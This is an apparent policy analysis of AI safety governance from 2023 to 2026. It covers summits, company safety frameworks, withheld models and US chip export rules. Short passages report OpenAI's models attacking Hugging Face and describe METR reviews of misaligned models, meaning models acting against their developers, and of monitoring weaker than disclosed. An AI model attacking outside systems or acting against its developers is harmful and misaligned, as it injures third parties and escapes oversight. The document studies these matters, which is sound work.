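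Biden also wanted the United States to lead. In his executive order, he cited the speed of AI progress as a reason to do so, but he treated building safeguards as part of leading.

The order lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The largest training runs probably didn't pass the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations until 2025, so it may have applied to few finished models or none. The order still required companies to report models they were planning.

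### Bletchley and Seoul

Two days after Biden signed, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. China and the United States both joined the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The two rarely agree on a text about this danger, and the countries reached this agreement by leaving out any limit on AI development. They resolved to study the risks together and encouraged developers to be open about how they managed them, in whatever way suited the context.

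A smaller group, which did not include China, went further on testing. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta recognised that models should be tested for serious dangers before and after release. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside tests took place, but did not claim the right to block a model that failed one. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to carry out testing. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, still tests frontier models.

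The second summit, in Seoul, produced the strongest promise of these two years. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable and to explain how it would stay below that level. If precautions could not keep the risk below it, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

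This promise covers development as well as release, so on paper it is a conditional pause. Its weakness is that each company applies the condition itself, so a company could keep its word and never have to stop if it set its threshold high. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's archive copy, lets each company set its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and assess for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. Thresholds are supposed to be clear enough for someone to tell when a model has crossed them, but companies only have to explain how outsiders take part in checking this, "if at all".

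Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had signed the pause letter, welcomed the commitments and said regulation would have to accompany them. At the end of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have taken the most important choice away from the companies, but the companies went on to write their own thresholds in their safety frameworks.

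### The veto of SB 1047

California came closest to a binding American rule. In August 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, meant to prevent large models from causing "critical harms" such as cyberattacks or the creation of weapons of mass destruction. Gluck (2024) explained in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that it would have made developers liable in some cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would also have had to put safeguards in place, overseen by a new state board, and be able to turn off models they directly controlled. OpenAI opposed the bill.

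Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection, set out in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored where a system was used, and so would impose strict standards on a large model doing something trivial but none on a small one making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. He still wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

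The point about small models is fair, though it supports covering more models rather than fewer. The point about use is weaker for the harms the bill addressed, because a model that can help design a weapon is dangerous even if it isn't deployed in a sensitive setting.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state prepare new safeguards. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power but requires less of their developers than the vetoed bill did. The burden on developers seems to have mattered more to him than the computing threshold.

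### How well companies kept the promises

The most thorough evidence on the White House commitments comes from Wang and colleagues. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. For the promise to protect model weights, for example, they looked for cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats and restrictions on which staff could access the weights. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

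The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

| Area | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically; the other half averaged 84% |
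| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero; none scored full marks |

(For the weights, the study gives 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The company scores it describes fit only the lower figure.)

Every company published some information about what its models could do, which also helped to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks named in the commitments. They were also the only two that had agreed to share non-public information with the government, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

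The poor result on weights matters to both sides of the present dispute, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards and the theft could cut the American lead. But a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their conduct. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The scores could also be too high. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable.

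Even a high score doesn't show that a promise changed anything, because the company may have planned to test its models anyway. Wang and colleagues also summarise an earlier inquiry in which *MIT Technology Review* questioned the first seven signatories directly and got answers from six. The magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information. The White House commitments did not include a promise to hold a model back, so neither inquiry could test one.

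### The four questions

The answers for the pledges and for Biden's order differ most on enforcement.

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided where the limit lay? | There was no limit on development; companies interpreted their own duties | Each company set its own thresholds | The government decided which models to report, and set no limit on them |
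| Who checked? | No official body; researchers used public documents | The company, with outsiders if it chose | The Commerce Department received reports, mostly on the companies' own tests |
| Who could compel a company? | Nobody, under the commitments themselves | Nobody, under the commitments themselves | The government could compel a report but not a halt |
| Who could undo it? | Each company | Each company, if it explained the change | The President |

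The order was binding in that companies could not opt out of reporting. That made it stronger than either pledge while it lasted, but a president could revoke it for every company at once. The White House commitments survived the change of president, as Wang and colleagues note. They had always depended on the companies keeping their word, and the regulation meant to replace them was not yet in place.

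## Company rules for holding back, 2023 to spring 2026

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for dangerous models, and three of them had already published safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit. By late 2025, 12 companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a California non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

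### From a threshold to a halt

The frameworks broadly follow the same steps. OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks, from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), are a clear example:

1. The company defines a threshold. A model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.
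2. Staff test the model. They use a version that hardly ever refuses a dangerous request, because they want to measure its full ability. If automated tests suggest that it may have reached a threshold, experts can investigate further.
3. The threshold determines the safeguards. A High model needs protection against misuse before release and stronger security during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it.
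4. If the safeguards are missing, a High model stays unreleased while work on it continues. At Critical, OpenAI is supposed to stop developing the model.

An internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI judges the test results and safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice. A high score doesn't automatically trigger action, because the group weighs it against other evidence. That can be sensible when a test is poor, but it also means outsiders can't be sure from the score what the company will do.

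### When each company would stop

The other two current texts are Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The three companies differ on whether a missing safeguard delays training or only release.

| Company | When it would stop or delay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At Critical, "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | Its leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
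| Google | External release "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable" | An internal body that the framework does not name |
| Anthropic | In two situations that depend on its rivals, "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust |

Google's rule mainly restricts release. If a model could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, Google must limit misuse before external release, but not before using the model internally or developing it further. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the rule also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development. Continued training does require adequate security for the weights, but Google can decide its security is adequate because it matches what other companies do.

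In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) said it would continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, and release it only if that risk was "medium" or lower. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI classifies models by capability and then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also removed persuasion, one of the original risk categories, from the framework.

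The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The company has since added manipulation and lower thresholds that trigger lighter checks. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the latest version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

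### What a careless rival changes

In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a provision that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

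The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the extra danger a model creates beyond what already exists. Suppose a rival's model helps with cyberattacks and barely filters requests. An attacker OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, so a strict filter prevents little harm and may frustrate honest users.

That argument works for misuse, but not for a model that escapes its developer's control. If two companies each run an independent 5% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.75%, so the second company nearly doubles the danger. OpenAI's provision nevertheless covers all its risk categories, including AI systems that improve themselves. Google considers rivals' models when judging safeguards against misuse, but doesn't list them as a factor when judging safeguards for automated AI research.

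Staying more protective than a rival also guarantees little if the rival is very careless. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise is stricter, but OpenAI itself assesses whether it has met that condition.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy depended less on what rivals did. PC Gamer quotes a passage that required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outran its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still contained a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

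Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that the old policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if the required safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

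Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. That could make the world more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The two remaining commitments to delay both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

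- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

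Neither commitment applies if even one close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. Anthropic expects that it will often lack this information. The policy therefore does not promise a delay in the situation that the race argument describes. Anthropic does say that it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too.

In a two-player game, Anthropic's old promise would be to pause whatever the other player did, and its new one would be closer to pausing if the other player does. The new approach can be sensible when the players are able to trust each other. But if every company adopted it, each could keep going while it waited for proof that the others were safe. The policy needs a way to verify what other companies are doing, and Anthropic cannot create that alone.

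thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments, and objects that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions. The objection is fair. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors make pausing expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected that to happen.

Anthropic replaced part of the promise with disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and it grades itself against those goals. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust's job is to protect the company's public mission.

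### Two models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic feared that attackers would benefit before anyone could repair them. It gave access to a limited group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could look for weaknesses in important software first.

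Anthropic's thresholds did not require this, because they cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The company had revised its policy on 2 April to make clear that it could pause whenever it saw fit. Mythos is therefore good evidence that a company can show restraint without a rule, but there is little evidence here about whether companies follow their rules when doing so is against their interests.

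The decision limited release but not the pace of development. By the time of the June export-control order, Anthropic had two more advanced models in service, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei later cited the delay of Mythos as one of several choices that had cost Anthropic a good deal. He conceded that a sceptic could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

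That August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its framework. It decided to slow work on the model until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the pause applied only to activities that did not meet OpenAI's stricter security requirements. Those requirements included isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights.

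OpenAI had also paused much of its model development for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical, its first model to reach that level.

This was a real interruption that no US law had required, but it was milder than the word "halt" suggests. The framework did not strictly require a halt while the rating was preliminary, and any halt would end once OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote those specifications itself and judged whether it had met them.

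### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Amodei's list of costly choices also included the dispute with the Pentagon, which concerned how the military could use Anthropic's models, not how fast the company developed them. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons because it wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It held that the law and the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do.

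The government cancelled the contract, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, finding that Anthropic was likely to show that they were unlawful retaliation. But on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the government could penalise a supplier in this way.

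The dispute shows that a company can refuse a powerful customer and that refusing can be expensive. It is poor evidence about whether a company would slow down, because Anthropic could keep both restrictions while training new models as fast as it liked.

### What outsiders can confirm

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information. The company mostly decides whether those conditions apply. It has invited reviews anyway. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research. METR also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version.

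In its next report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. This was a serious lapse in one of the few safeguards that the policy commits Anthropic to maintain regardless of what its competitors do, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

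METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment and published its findings on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR also believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

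So METR could confirm the rating but not the method behind it. That is a weak basis for trusting the next rating, because the main reason for thinking the risk is low becomes less convincing as models become more capable. The review also shows why access to unpublished information matters, since someone who read only the public report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring.

In November, another METR study concerned a threshold in Anthropic's policy. After about 11 weeks of reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the result might not extend to messier work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR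 thought AI itself was a large part of the reason for the speedup.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused in large part by automated research and likely to lead to still faster progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. Under the policy, crossing the threshold affects whether a model counts as highly capable, and therefore whether the commitments to delay could apply. Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and it had revised the definition in both April and July. Its redactions also prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

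### Knowledge, speed and commercial pressure

The best argument for company limits is that developers know most about their models and can act first. Anthropic's staff saw how well Mythos could attack software, and months later OpenAI's staff found signs of Critical capabilities in Astra. Both companies acted before releasing their models to the public, which a regulator without access to unreleased models could not have done. Companies can also correct a bad rule quickly. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late and said the extra time had improved the tests. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

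The same example shows the weakness of rules that companies write for themselves. A company that misses a deadline can extend it, perhaps for good reasons, and nobody else has to agree. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter, such as giving the trust power to approve outside reviewers. But the board can approve a change after consulting the trust, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect.

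Commercial pressure makes this freedom more dangerous. When METR published its November study, Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that could be the largest ever. A long halt would reduce what investors might earn and give competitors time to catch up. A company under that pressure can keep developing its models without breaking its framework, because the texts let it decide whether a test was inconclusive, a safeguard is adequate or a competitor is too close.

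Company limits are more credible for short delays and restricted releases than for a long slowdown. Mythos and Astra are evidence that companies will accept the first two, but no framework has yet led a frontier developer to stop training for long while its rivals continued.

Google and Anthropic acknowledge part of the problem in their frameworks. Google writes that some safeguards are much less useful to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic recommends that third parties oversee all relevant developers and decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

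## 2025: leadership becomes declared United States policy

Donald Trump removed the safety duties in Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety when he revoked it, but he kept the aim of American leadership in AI. For the next six months, he left in place Biden's order on the infrastructure that American AI would need to compete, which Biden had signed six days before leaving office, according to Counsel Stack.

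### Executive Order 14179

Three days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It does not define dominance, so the policy could mean a lead in models, chips, data centres or the use of AI.

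Trump told three senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

The only danger Trump named was AI with "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and he mentioned none of the dangers that Biden's order had covered. Agencies could still work on safety, but a measure from 2023 could stay in place only if it did not hinder US dominance in AI.

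### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance spoke at an AI summit in Paris, the successor to the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips.

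The risks Vance discussed came mostly from other governments. He said that authoritarian states had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and that the administration would stop them. Hodges (2025) reported in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* that Vance also conceded that safety concerns did not all "go out the window".

Vance also warned about regulatory capture. He argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. That is a sensible question, though rules can serve both. Large companies also don't always want such rules. OpenAI, for example, had opposed California's SB 1047 months earlier.

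More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, and the United States did not, according to the Associated Press (2025).

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. It opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. According to the introduction, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an edition with comments by researchers at the Washington think tank, reproduces that passage.

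The plan is more specific about leadership than the January order. Its three pillars, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives in full, cover different kinds of lead:

- **Accelerate AI Innovation** concerns models and their use. The United States should have the most powerful systems and also apply them best.
- **Build American AI Infrastructure** concerns data centres, along with the electricity and chip factories they depend on.
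- **Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security** concerns the spread of American technology to allies and the denial of advanced chips to rivals.

The White House thought the country already led in models, chip performance and data-centre construction. But it wrote that slow adoption by large organisations, rather than a shortage of models, was holding back the benefits of AI. If so, slowing the frontier for a while would cost the economy less than opponents of a slowdown suggest, because companies would still have much to gain from existing models.

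The plan also gives more attention to risk than its title implies. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. It proposes that the Pentagon's research agency lead a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. It also warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

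CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, was to evaluate frontier models for these dangers "in partnership with frontier AI developers". One reason was that the government could learn from American models what foreign rivals would soon have. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed this part of the plan but noted in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) that its value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

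The section on evaluation does not propose requiring companies to submit their models, or letting anyone hold back a model that did badly. Elsewhere, the plan suggests that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law. The list of security risks does not include loss of human control, although the research programme would help with that problem.

### Permits and export packages

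The White House wanted to build data centres faster by shortening the environmental reviews that federal agencies normally have to complete before they approve a large project. The plan proposed new "categorical exclusions", which exempt a type of work from detailed review because it usually does little harm. It also proposed a nationwide water permit for data centres, wider use of a fast-track permit process and the use of federal land for data centres and their power plants. Trump replaced Biden's infrastructure order with his own on the day the plan appeared.

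The export programme aims to make American AI the most widely used. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, software and applications. The Commerce Department selects some of the packages, and other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, help arrange the deals. The White House argued that countries unable to buy American technology would turn to America's rivals. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to 12 months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

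### Chips for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In the action plan, the White House supported strong controls and proposed location checks on chips and new controls on the parts of chipmaking machines. But in 2025 it both tightened and loosened its limits on chip sales. In April it stopped Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, from selling China the H20, a processor designed to comply with earlier limits. Three months later it told Nvidia that sales could resume, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

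In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful chip. A rule published in January 2026 replaced the presumption that the government would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
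- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to customers in the United States.
- Buyers had to screen their own customers and follow export rules.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- H200s that entered the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

From December to May the Commerce Department approved almost 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Tencent was allowed to buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had already put it on a list of companies it links to China's military. Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that three other approved buyers, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, joined that list in June. The department also refused some requests.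 Alibaba sought roughly 950,000 chips and got 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

The screening also missed things that a visit might have revealed. The *New York Times* visited the registered address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

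Far fewer chips arrived than the approvals suggest. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s. China was also restricting imports, because it wanted its companies to use domestic chips. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter the mainland. Nvidia then stopped shipping them and did not publicly explain why.

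### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, without importing any. The administration dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licences, in 2025 and did not replace it for a year and a half, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use their chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or about 20 other places. The threshold is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 10^15 operations a second each, 750 chips would need more than four years to perform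 the 10^26 operations that California uses to define a frontier model. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent a Chinese company from training such a model on rented chips in any useful time. Data centres that share the work count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a training run between them.

The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. A foreign data centre needs permission to start renting them to a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, soon cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, Korea JoongAng Daily reported.

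The legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office, had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. BIS had also asked Congress for a law covering the practice, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company could use both facts against the rule in court. The government was itself divided. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

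### Whether selling chips keeps a lead or spends it

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that a complete ban would push China to develop its own chips, while sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. In testimony quoted by HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026), he accepted that national security required some boundaries. Kessler likewise said in January that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the worry behind this position, which is that without Nvidia, the Chinese company Huawei would have a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips.

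Huang has a financial interest in the answer, but his argument should be judged on its merits. Its main weakness is that Beijing limited H200 imports even after Washington allowed them. A government that turns away American chips to help its own industry is unlikely to abandon that industry because more American chips are available. Huang could answer that China behaves this way because of earlier American bans. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that selling chips now would change China's behavior.

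The downside of selling is easier to estimate. If each of Tencent's 150,000 chips performed about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H200, they could perform 10^26 operations in about eight days at full capacity, or a few weeks in practice. The approval gave one Chinese company permission to buy enough computing power for frontier training. Since advanced chips are what China most lacks, large sales would give up some of the American lead in models to protect a lead in the chip market. Someone who mainly wants American hardware to be the world's standard could accept that exchange, but someone who wants a lead in models, whether to win or to have time to slow down, should not.

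By December 2026, Congress was moving towards tighter chip controls. Nvidia's Huang had resigned in November after reports of his relationship with a Chinese executive who, US officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. He returned 11 days later. He denied that the relationship had compromised national security. According to Representative Gregory Meeks in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Huang also accepted that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, but did not specifically say that they were Nvidia's. One bill before Congress would let it block licences for chip sales much as it can block arms sales, and another would require location tracking. Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had announced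 location checks for some overseas cloud customers.

### A proposed ban and the American answer to global rules

On 22 October 2025, while the administration was deciding which chips to sell, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Neither would be enough on its own to lift the ban.

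The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Prince Harry. This range makes it harder to dismiss the idea as the project of one party or industry. But they could agree partly because the sentence leaves open who would measure consensus or public support, how anyone would recognise a forbidden system in time, and who would enforce the ban.

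The administration did not adopt the proposal. In December Trump signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order against state AI laws. In it he wrote that AI leadership would promote American "dominance across many domains" and described Biden's approach as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Kratsios called on governments to reject global governance of AI, arguing that AI could not bring a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control". According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he offered them "real AI sovereignty" instead, which meant using the best technology for their own people's benefit and keeping sensitive data at home. He said they could build on American products,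 with support from new financing and Peace Corps technical volunteers. He also announced work on security standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The November chip rule limits that offer of sovereignty. A data centre in Malaysia that runs on American chips may need the US government's permission before taking on a large Chinese customer. The United States rejected rules made jointly with other governments while extending its own rules into their territory.

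### Which limits the administration accepts

The administration's plans and rules treat different activities very differently.

| Activity | Limit | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model in the United States | None in the 2025 plan | Nobody |
| Testing it for dangerous abilities | Developers cooperate with CAISI | Nobody |
| Selling a language model to the government | It must be "free from top-down ideological bias" | Agencies, by refusing to buy |
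| Buying synthetic DNA at a federally funded institution | The supplier must screen orders and customers | The government, through its funding rules |
| Supplying advanced chips or rented computing power to Chinese companies | A licence, above set thresholds | The Commerce Department |

The DNA proposal is the clearest evidence that the White House did not oppose binding safety rules in principle. The White House wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", because AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. It asked for nothing comparable from the companies that build AI models. It also set conditions in the procurement rule, but that rule concerns political bias, and a company can avoid it by not selling to the government.

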